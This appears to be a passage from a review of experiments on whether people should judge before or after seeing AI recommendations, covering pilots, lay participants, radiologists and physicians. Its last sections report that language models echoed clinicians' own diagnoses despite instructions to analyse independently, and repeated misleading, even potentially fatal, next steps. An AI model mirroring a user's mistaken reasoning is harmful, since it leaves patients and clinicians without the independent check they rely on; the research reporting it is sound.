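- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

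Comparing the second and fourth versions tests the effect of order more directly than the Mars experiments did. Both versions gave pilots recommendations, but only the combined version let them study the list of airports first. Pilots with the combined version also had more practice with the tablet, which could explain part of any difference.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible option that 30 of the 32 pilots chose. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the system recommended Casablanca. Pilots consulted in advance had preferred Faro or Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance, but 31 pilots chose Casablanca. These included seven of the eight pilots who had no AI, so the high agreement is not evidence that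 the recommendation persuaded anyone.

In the third emergency, Hamburg airport had closed, and the system recommended nearby Hanover. It did not consider the other flights to Hamburg, many of which would also divert to Hanover and fill it. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed. They counted it as overreliance if a pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

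| | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI | – | 85 seconds | 99 seconds | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendation version led to significantly more overreliance than having no AI (p = 0.02). That test assumed that AI could only increase overreliance, and without this assumption the p-value is about 0.04. The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only eight pilots. The estimated risk of overreliance was six times as high as without AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly lower than without AI to 39 times as high.

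Six of eight pilots were overreliant with recommendations alone, compared with three of eight with the combined version. This comparison is the most relevant to order, and it favours showing context first, but the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.3). The second row of the table also favours context first, since as many pilots thought of the traffic with the combined version as with no AI.

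Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although nobody had recommended it. The system had highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several other airports, including Berlin, which was a good alternative. Pilots without AI saw the same runway reports, and those who mentioned them dismissed them as not critical. Many pilots who saw the highlights also judged the runways safe, but found the red hard to ignore. One said it had made him look at Hanover. Information about the situation can steer people towards an answer much as a recommendation does if the system selects which facts to highlight.

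### Reasoning forward and backward

After the engine failure, decisions were slightly faster with continuous support than with recommendations alone, although the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had expected continuous support to slow decisions. The evidence of time saved over having no AI was strongest for the combined version (p = 0.006), followed by continuous support (p = 0.025), and weaker for recommendations alone (p = 0.066).

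In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues call this statistically significant, but only at a threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.073). Decision times barely differed in the third emergency, which involved no time pressure.

Timing started when the pilot called up the tablet or switched it to emergency mode, so it excluded any time spent studying airports earlier in the flight. Continuous support may not have reduced the total work, but it let pilots do some of it before the emergency, which matters because a passenger with a heart attack needs a fast response.

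The researchers recorded the pilots thinking aloud to work out how they had reached their decisions. In the medical emergency, half of the pilots who saw only recommendations reasoned backward, by considering only the first airport and checking whether anything ruled it out. Of the eight pilots with the combined version, six reasoned forward from the facts to an airport and then treated the recommendation as confirmation, which saved them a longer check.

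This interpretation is plausible, but the same behaviour can have different causes. After the engine failure, three pilots with the combined version considered only the system's top recommendation, while none of the pilots with recommendations alone did so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the recommendation may have matched what those three had already seen in normal flight. The pilots could equally have learned to trust the system and stopped looking. Researchers cannot always tell which happened from what pilots say while thinking aloud, because a pilot can sincerely but mistakenly claim to have favoured an airport all along.

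Some pilots edited the system's criteria until it recommended the airport they preferred, then took the recommendation as confirmation. A recommendation obtained this way adds little independent evidence. However, the controls did sometimes expose a disagreement worth examining. One pilot reconsidered his choice because he could not get the system to recommend it.

Forward reasoning was also easy to disrupt. Pilots with an engine failure first had to secure the engine, which took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to get their bearings again. Before the closure of Hamburg, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly. Their plans didn't apply because they needed an airport near their destination. Preparation helped most clearly in the medical emergency, where pilots could go straight from normal flight to the decision and needed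 the nearest suitable airport.

The setting was more realistic than in most experiments on recommenders, but each pilot flew alone, while airliners normally have two pilots. In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 said the quick overview of information was the most useful feature, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful.

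Some suggested that the system show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided. One compared this to how a good captain works with a first officer. If the captain names an airport first, the first officer tends to agree, and the crew loses the chance for one of them to notice the other's mistake.

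## Judging before or after the recommendation: experiments with lay participants

The pilots suggested deciding first and seeing the recommendation afterwards. Researchers have tested this with members of the public, using online tasks that take a few minutes to learn. The experiments below always give participants the facts of the case, but vary whether they judge it before seeing the recommendation.

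### Estimating risk with an algorithm

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 participants to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and 732 participants to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person read 40 short profiles of real cases and answered in steps of 10 percentage points. The algorithm's estimates came from models trained on court and loan records, so its errors were not scripted for the experiment.

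One group worked without the algorithm. A second saw the algorithm's estimate beside the profile. A third made an estimate from the profile alone, then saw the algorithm's estimate and answered again. Of three other groups, one saw the algorithm's estimate already filled in as the answer, one received an explanation with the estimate, and one learned the real outcome after each case.

Each answer scored 1 − (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 1, and answering 50% every time scores 0.75.

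| Average score | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown beside the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgement first: initial estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judgement first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who judged first made the most accurate final estimates in both settings. Their advantage over people who saw the algorithm's estimate beside the profile was small but statistically significant (p = 0.041 and p = 0.019). Green and Chen calculate that showing people estimates from an algorithm roughly 1% more accurate would have improved their accuracy by the same amount.

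Much of the benefit came before participants saw the algorithm's estimate for a case. Their initial estimates already contained about two-thirds of the improvement over people working alone in the pretrial setting, and three-quarters in the loans setting. Green and Chen attribute this to participants learning to estimate better by comparing their own estimates with the algorithm's in case after case. Learning the real outcomes did not help in the same way, because participants began to answer closer to 0% or 100%, and their scores fell below those of people who only saw the algorithm's estimate.

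Participants who judged first did not learn when to rely on the algorithm. How far they moved towards its estimate was not significantly related to how good that estimate was. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the algorithm performed better for some than for others. In the judgement-first group, participants who had seen it perform better tended to rate it as less accurate.

Participants who judged first also showed a smaller racial disparity in the pretrial setting. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own, participants who saw it beside the profile moved 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants but only 12% for white defendants, a gap of 38 percentage points. The gap was 7 points among participants who judged first. Part of this drop may come from how Green and Chen measured movement. For participants who judged first, they measured it from each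 person's own initial estimate, which could already contain bias. For everyone else, they measured it from the average estimate of the group without the algorithm. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing final answers with the algorithm's estimates. Relative to those estimates, participants rated Black defendants 2.3 percentage points riskier than white defendants when they saw the estimate beside the profile, and 0.6 points riskier when they judged first.

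The contrast between the groups may be weaker than it looks, because some participants said they avoided looking at the algorithm's estimate until they had reached their own conclusion. More than 90% of participants called the experiment very or extremely clear, and more than half found it very or extremely enjoyable. These figures combine all six groups, so they do not show how people felt about answering every question twice.

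### Judging first as a cognitive forcing function

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a measure, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out", that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision and makes the doctor analyse the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI recommendations in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people decide how far to follow a system based on a general view of its competence and seldom weigh each recommendation on its merits, so an explanation may only make the system look more competent.

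The task was to look at a picture of a meal, remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. Participants made both choices from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI was right three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it imitated a failure of vision by overlooking the main source of carbohydrate and suggesting a replacement for something else on the plate. Participants could find the mistake by looking at the picture.

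The researchers analysed 199 people, most of whom used two different designs for 12 scored questions each. Some questions came with no AI. Two "simple" designs showed the recommendation and an explanation at once, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The remaining three were forcing designs:

- Participants made an unaided choice, then saw the recommendation and could revise it.
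- Participants waited 30 seconds for the recommendation while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

When the AI was wrong, people using the simple designs chose its incorrect ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs (p = 0.003). People found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy seen with the simple designs.

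Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the simple designs and 57% with the forcing designs, compared with 42% without AI. Compared with the simple designs, the forcing designs therefore changed which questions people got wrong more than how many they got wrong.

These figures pool the three forcing designs, so they give no separate estimate for judging first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, but each was tested on only a share of the participants, so modest differences could have gone undetected. The experiment therefore could not establish whether a 30-second wait works about as well as recording an answer. If it does, the benefit comes mainly from having time to think before the recommendation arrives, and recording an answer adds little.

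Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but neither difference was significant, and they found the task no more difficult. The abstract describes a stronger trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. That conclusion rests largely on a correlation in which people who trusted and liked their design more did worse when the AI was wrong. Someone who is content to follow the AI would rate it highly and repeat its mistakes, so the correlation does not show that people trust or like a system less when it makes them think first.

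Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by "need for cognition", a trait reflecting how much someone enjoys mental effort. With the forcing designs, choosing the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among those high in the trait and from 50% to 37% among those low in it, though the second drop was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing designs could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, because when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). It was the participants high in the trait who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

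### Judging criminal cases before or after the AI

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of judging first, with no other intervention. They modelled their task on RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its rating and confirm or modify it without first recording their own judgement. Officials reportedly disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend.

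In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness testimonies that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, two of them less clearly than the rest. Everyone then completed two steps. In one, they saw the AI's assessment, a high or low probability of guilt, and confirmed or modified it. In the other, they gave their own judgement of high, medium or low with the AI's assessment off the screen. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to see the AI's assessment first and 74 to judge first. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and the researchers didn't tell anyone how accurate it was.

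The preregistered second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries, who each judged nine cases. The AI got three of the cases wrong, but never the first one. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous testimonies, so every case had an obvious answer. Participants now gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high), but still used the three levels to confirm or modify the AI's assessment.

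| | AI's assessment first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, the case the AI got wrong** | | |
| Own judgement correct (AI off the screen) | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong assessment | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| **First experiment, the two cases the AI got right** | | |
| Own judgement correct in both | 63.2% | 35.1% |
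| **Second experiment, the three cases the AI got wrong** | | |
| Average rating of guilt when testimonies pointed to innocence | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| Average rating of guilt when testimonies pointed to guilt | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| Correct in all three when confirming or modifying | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Accepted at least one wrong assessment | 24.2% | 21.1% |

Participants' judgements were clearly better when made before seeing a wrong AI assessment than after (p < 0.001 in the first experiment). In the second experiment, a wrong assessment shifted the average rating about ten points towards the AI's answer, even though the testimonies left no real doubt about the correct answer.

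Reading the facts first gave participants a chance to form a view, but did not fully protect that view from a wrong AI assessment. Everyone read the testimonies before the AI's assessment appeared, and those who then saw a wrong assessment still gave worse judgements than people who had not seen one.

The comparison shows the harm done by wrong advice, much as a comparison with an unaided group would, because the judgement-first group gave their own judgement before seeing any advice on the case. It does not show that judging first leads to better decisions. A test of whether judging first protects a decision must look at what people did after seeing the wrong assessment.

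By that test, judging first made little difference. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were initially right about the case the AI got wrong. After they saw its assessment, only 32 were right, so at least 17 people abandoned a correct answer. The two groups' accuracy at this step did not differ significantly (p = 0.256). In the second experiment, their accuracy was almost identical (p = 0.765), and so were the shares who accepted at least one wrong assessment (p = 0.545).

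Few people adopted the AI's error outright. Wrong advice mostly turned clear judgements into uncertain ones. In the first experiment, 32 of the 74 people who judged first ended up choosing "medium", as did 35 of the 76 who saw the AI's advice first. Agudo and colleagues included this middle option because real risk tools have one, but many decisions don't allow one. A commander who becomes unsure still has to execute or abort, and the experiment does not show which way these participants would have gone without a middle option.

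Acceptance was also much lower in the laboratory than among RisCanvi's users, who almost always agree with its ratings. In the laboratory, the AI's errors contradicted every witness, which made them unusually easy to notice. The Catalan officials who use RisCanvi also need a second person to approve any change to a rating, so confirming it is less work than changing it.

### What results from wrong recommendations can show

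Cases in which the AI is wrong show how far bad advice pulls people from what they would otherwise have decided. These cases alone cannot show whether an arrangement is good overall, because people who distrusted all advice would also do well on them. If the AI were always wrong in an experiment, attentive participants could also work this out and reverse its advice.

In the first experiment, seeing the AI's assessment before judging helped people when the AI was right. Of those who had seen it, 63.2% judged both of these cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not seen it yet. If each person's chances were the same in both cases, those figures correspond to about 79% and 59% accuracy per case. Over all three cases, with the AI right in two of them, the help and the harm would nearly cancel out, with accuracy of roughly 65% for judgements made after the AI's assessment and 62%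 for those made before it.

In the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues found no significant benefit from correct advice in either type of case and concluded that such advice may be less useful than it seems. The overall test weakens that conclusion, since it did find a small effect in the helpful direction (p = 0.022). There was also little room for improvement, because participants who had only read the testimonies already gave average ratings of 18.9 and 77.8. When five witnesses have made the answer obvious, an assessment that agrees with them can improve judgments only slightly, but one that contradicts them can make judgments much worse. Correct advice would probably matter more in harder cases.

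Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and asking a third party to examine any disagreement. Participants' initial judgements were better than the answers they gave after seeing a wrong AI assessment, but that advantage disappeared when participants revised those judgements themselves. A third party who could see both the initial judgement and the AI's assessment would still have the better answer to work with.

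### Explanations that answer the person's own choice

Once a person has recorded a judgement, an AI system's explanation can also respond to it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that compare the AI's answer with an alternative. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, an ordinary explanation listed the reasons for choosing Pilates. A contrastive one presented resistance training as possibly better for building muscle, but Pilates as better for her flexibility.

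Some participants saw a contrastive explanation before choosing, which compared the AI's answer with either a predicted human answer or a random one. Others chose first, and the explanation compared the AI's answer with theirs. If the two answers matched, they received an ordinary explanation supporting their choice. The simulated AI was right in about 71% of cases, while people working alone were right in about 30%.

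Judging first did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who had chosen first ended up with its answer 59% of the time, compared with 58% both for those who saw an ordinary explanation at the outset and for those who saw the contrastive explanation with a predicted alternative. The difference between seeing the contrastive explanation after choosing and seeing it before was close to zero (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.24 standard deviations). An effect as large as the 0.36 reduction in choosing the AI's wrong ingredient in the meal experiment was therefore unlikely here.

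Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations were persuasive because they addressed each person's own choice and gave evidence that it was inferior. If people discount advice mainly because they cannot see the adviser's reasons, a contrastive explanation should be hard to resist, since it contains those reasons and evidence against the person's own. This corrects mistakes when the AI is right, but it can lead people to abandon good answers when the AI is wrong. In this experiment, a language model wrote equally fluent arguments for right and wrong recommendations.

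The experiment did not test this account directly. No group chose first and then received an ordinary explanation regardless of their answer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of choosing first.

The design of the AI's errors offers another explanation. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, as predicted by a model of human answers. Many participants may have picked that exercise before seeing the AI's answer, and judging first cannot protect someone who starts with the same mistake. Buçinca and colleagues would still have counted these people as overreliant, because they counted any agreement with a wrong recommendation as overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure as an approximation.

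Participants who chose first and then had the AI critique their choice felt less competent, less free to decide and less connected to the AI than those who saw the contrastive explanation beforehand. They still learned, scoring 43% on later questions without AI, compared with 32% for people who had never had its help, but those who saw the predicted alternative before choosing scored 47%.

Conversation gives a system further chances to persuade. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, about 90% of students gave way to an AI assistant on a question they had already answered. All the students answered before talking to the assistant, so the experiment shows that answering first can offer little protection against persuasion. It does not measure how much worse they would have done without answering first.

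The same limit applies to the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, in which all participants made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Afterwards, they had to identify which features the AI's explanation had highlighted. This made them attend to the AI's reasons but did not require them to revisit their own. A more recent study, *First Impressions* (2026), examines how the placement of an AI summary affects its influence on shopping decisions, where people may also suspect a commercial motive.

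### Better discrimination or less acceptance

Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to tell good advice from bad, so accepting less of both does not meet it.

The meal experiment allows a rough test of how well people told right recommendations from wrong ones, measured as sensitivity (d′). Nine of every 12 scored questions came with a right recommendation, so subtracting the results for wrong recommendations from the overall accuracy gives the rate at which people accepted right ones, which is needed to calculate d′.

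| Meal experiment | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| **Ingredient to remove** | | |
| Accepted right recommendations (calculated) | 72% | 67% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 64% | 48% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| **Complete replacement, both ingredients** | | |
| Accepted right recommendations (calculated) | 46% | 41% |
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 30% | 26% |
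| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first choice, people using the forcing designs accepted somewhat less good advice and much less bad advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. For the complete decision, they accepted less of both, and their ability to tell them apart stayed the same. These calculations use rounded averages and combine the design in which people judged first with those in which they waited for the advice or asked for it, so small differences mean little.

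One plausible reason for the difference is that participants could check the first choice against the picture. Choosing the best replacement also required comparing flavours and carbohydrate content, which few people know well, and unaided participants got the complete decision right only 17% of the time. Thinking first can help people spot a bad recommendation only if their own judgment is reliable enough to compare it with.

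The other experiments add little evidence that participants became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Green and Chen's participants became more accurate, but they did not rely more on the better estimates, and much of the gain came from improvement in their own estimates. Agudo and colleagues report how often participants accepted wrong assessments, which the order barely changed, but not how often they accepted correct ones.

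If the benefit of judging first depends on how good the initial judgement is, people with relevant training should benefit more than the participants in these experiments. Agudo and colleagues used laypeople partly because earlier work on risk tools in the courts had found that laypeople and professionals behave alike. Trials with clinicians, who can check a recommendation against far more knowledge of their own, test whether this is also true in medicine.

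## Judging before or after the recommendation: experiments with clinicians

The lay participants who judged a case first often gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Clinicians know far more about their cases, which may give them better reasons to keep a correct answer but may also make them hold on more firmly to a wrong one.

### Veterinary radiologists and AI flags

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, they decided which of 33 findings were present and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading, then saw the flags and could revise it.

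Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who first read the images without them. The difference was significant only by the lenient threshold the researchers had set (one-sided p = 0.07, against a threshold of 0.1).

Findings close to the 60% threshold give clearer evidence of the flags' effect, because the AI's confidence was similar on both sides but it flagged only those above the threshold. Among radiologists who saw the flags from the start, the share reporting a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who made their own reading first, the share rose from 25% to 40%. The flag therefore had more influence on radiologists who had not yet committed to a reading.

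Fogliato and colleagues also report that radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its flags immediately and 89% when they made their own reading first (one-sided p = 0.04). Both percentages are high because the form preset every answer to "no" and the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who changed nothing would have matched the AI 89% of the time. That radiologist would also have been right on about 93% of findings, since only 7% were present, compared with 91% and 90% for the two groups.

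The radiologists who read first hardly used the AI as a second opinion. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Both groups wanted a colleague's opinion on about 1% of findings overall, but those who read first wanted one less often when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged. They wanted a colleague's opinion on 6% of these findings, compared with 11% for the radiologists who saw the AI's flags at once. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 9% and 22%. The groups were small and some radiologists never asked for a colleague's opinion, so the averages depend heavily on a few people.

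If the pattern is real, judging first has a drawback that accuracy scores do not capture. Doctors who have already committed to an answer seem less troubled by the AI's disagreement, so in a hospital that relies on them to pass disputed cases to a colleague, they would pass on fewer.

Seeing the flags at once had much less effect on critical findings than on others. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the flags at once and 65% when they read the images first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers looked for this difference only after seeing their results, so it needs confirmation. It suggests that experts check more carefully when an animal's life is at stake, and that results from routine findings may overstate how much order affects serious ones.

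Reading first did not slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Radiologists who read first called the AI helpful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Neither group had the dogs' clinical histories, which radiologists normally have. A separate radiology experiment examines clinical history.

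### Breast ultrasound with an AI score

Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues had earlier compared the same two arrangements, with three breast radiologists and 500 ultrasound cases, in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2018). An AI system scored how likely each lesion was to be malignant. The radiologists first rated each case unaided, then saw the score and rated the case again. Four weeks later, they rated 450 of the cases with the score visible from the start.

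The table gives each radiologist's area under the curve, which is the probability that they rate a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the AI system alone reached 0.86.

| | Unaided | Rated first, then saw the score | Saw the score with the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Second radiologist | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
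| Third radiologist | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

On average, the radiologists improved about twice as much when they saw the score with the images as when they rated the images before seeing it. All three were significantly better than unaided when they saw the score with the images, but none was when they rated first, although one radiologist's improvement was close to significant (p = 0.053). Barinov and colleagues tested each arrangement against unaided reading but did not test the two against each other.

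The order of the sessions weakens the comparison. In the first session, every radiologist rated each case before seeing its score. In the second, four weeks later, they saw the score with the images. By then they had already seen every case and its score, and had practised with the system on hundreds of cases. Four weeks may be long enough to forget individual lesions, but not to lose that practice. The first author also worked for Koios Medical, which sells the system.

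Previous research on software that detects suspicious areas had found little difference between the two arrangements. Barinov and colleagues suggest that this is because detection and diagnosis are different tasks. A radiologist who has marked two suspicious areas can accept a third from the software without giving up either of their own. But if a diagnostic score contradicts a conclusion the radiologist has already reached, they have to abandon the conclusion or dismiss the score. By this reasoning, the order should matter most for recommendations such as "execute" or "abort", because a person can't accept a conflicting recommendation and also keep their own answer.

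When the score was visible from the start, the radiologists also agreed with one another more closely than each had agreed with their own unaided ratings four weeks apart. Some of this agreement came from seeing the same score, so if the score is wrong, a second radiologist who has seen it is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

### Physicians working with a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a conversational AI. The 70 participants were licensed physicians in the United States, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 were still in training. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two workflows:

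- **AI first:** Physicians pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4, which listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. They then wrote their own answers. In this group, 27 physicians completed 108 cases.
- **AI second:** Physicians wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case along with those answers, read the AI's analysis, and revised or kept what they had written. In this group, 43 physicians completed 146 cases.

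The AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's and criticising each one. Physicians in the AI-second group saw this table automatically, while those in the AI-first group could ask for it, so the two workflows differed in more than their order.

For each case, participants had to give three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two physicians marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

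| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22). Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.7-point advantage for judging first to a 7.6-point advantage for seeing the AI first. A large benefit from judging first is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the two orders may still differ.

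The AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most directly affect a patient. It scored 8.9 points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16, p = 0.026), or about a third of a mark out of four. The groups scored almost the same on evidence for and against each diagnosis.

That result is weaker than its p-value suggests. It was one of several secondary outcomes, so the chance that at least one would look significant by luck was higher than 5%. The test also compared cases, although each physician completed three or four on average. Cases from the same physician tend to be similar, and a test that ignores this usually gives a p-value that is too small. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

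Physicians in the AI-second group took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631 (p = 0.11). Six physicians in that group did not follow the instructions on every case. Excluding their cases raises the group's average to 723 seconds and makes the difference significant (p = 0.016).

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were willing to revise their answers. Fourteen of the 43 in the AI-second group wrote nothing to the AI beyond what the task required, yet all 14 changed some answers after reading its analysis. One likely reason is that the AI gave arguments and criticised the physician's own diagnoses, whereas the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage. Research on human advice similarly found that people discount advice partly because they cannot see the reasons behind it.

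### Where the 75% baseline came from

The 75% is the average score of the answers that physicians in the AI-second group wrote before they saw the AI's analysis. No group in the trial worked entirely without AI. The gain from 75% to 82% therefore compares the same physicians on the same cases before and after AI help, while the gain from 75% to 85% compares different physicians.

A before-and-after gain combines the effect of the AI with the effect of anything else that changed between the two answers. Some physicians would probably have improved just by looking at the case again. Others may have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise. A group that reviewed its own answers without AI would have shown how much of the seven points came from looking again.

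An earlier trial gives some evidence that the baseline was not unusually low. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used the same cases and scoring, and physicians with only conventional resources had a median score of 74%.

Goh and colleagues found that access to an ordinary language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores, even though the model did very well alone. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement in their trial to the customised workflow. However, 32% of participants in the Goh trial had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in the Everett trial, so greater familiarity with AI may also have contributed.

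The initial answers also show when AI help did harm. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases after physicians read the AI's analysis, and fell in 12. The same count is not possible for the AI-first group, because those physicians recorded no initial answers.

### A second opinion from an AI that has the first one

Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. While reading the transcripts, they noticed that the AI's analysis often resembled what the physician had just written. They sampled 58 AI analyses, half from each group, and counted how many of the physician's three initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list.

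All three appeared in 48% of the AI-second cases. For the AI-first cases, the researchers compared the AI's lists with the other group's answers, which the AI had never received, and all three appeared in only 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference in diagnoses.

Here the physician's answer influenced the AI's, which is the reverse of the usual concern about anchoring. Telling a language model to ignore part of its input does not remove that part, so the physician's diagnoses could still affect every word the AI produced.

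The overlap makes the AI's agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 70 cases, and the shared answer will be right in about 96% of those. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer half the time, they will agree in 85 cases, but the shared answer will be right in only about 84% of them. The AI will also contradict only about 11 of the doctor's 25 mistakes, compared with 22 or 23 for an independent AI.

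The overlap also makes the comparison between the two workflows harder to interpret. Physicians in the AI-second group recorded a judgement first, but their answers probably influenced the advice they then received. If AI second really is slightly worse, physicians may have clung to their first answers, the AI's analysis may have been less useful, or both. To separate these explanations, a study would need a group that judged first and then saw an AI analysis based on the case alone.

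### How clinicians' input changes an AI's answers

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this influence in simulations with no clinician participants. The simulations used 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight language models. The configurations differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration analysed every case under three conditions: without clinician input, with an expert's reasoning that included the correct diagnosis, and with the reasoning of an imagined inexperienced clinician who had missed it.

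The researchers also reran the cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues using GPT-4o. At least three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 8.3% of runs without the clinician's input and 79.4% of runs with it. The overlap in the original trial was therefore not due to the particular 58 analyses the researchers sampled.

The models included the correct diagnosis more often when given the expert's reasoning, by 20.4 percentage points on average. They included it less often when given the misleading reasoning, by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. A doctor gains little from an AI that repeats a correct diagnosis the doctor has just supplied, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate such repetition from better reasoning. The loss, though smaller, is more serious because a doctor who has missed the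 diagnosis is the one who most needs an independent opinion.

Misleading reasoning affected some models much more than others. It lowered GPT-4o's rate of including the correct diagnosis by 29.8 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Gemini 3 Pro's. The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, some of them potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

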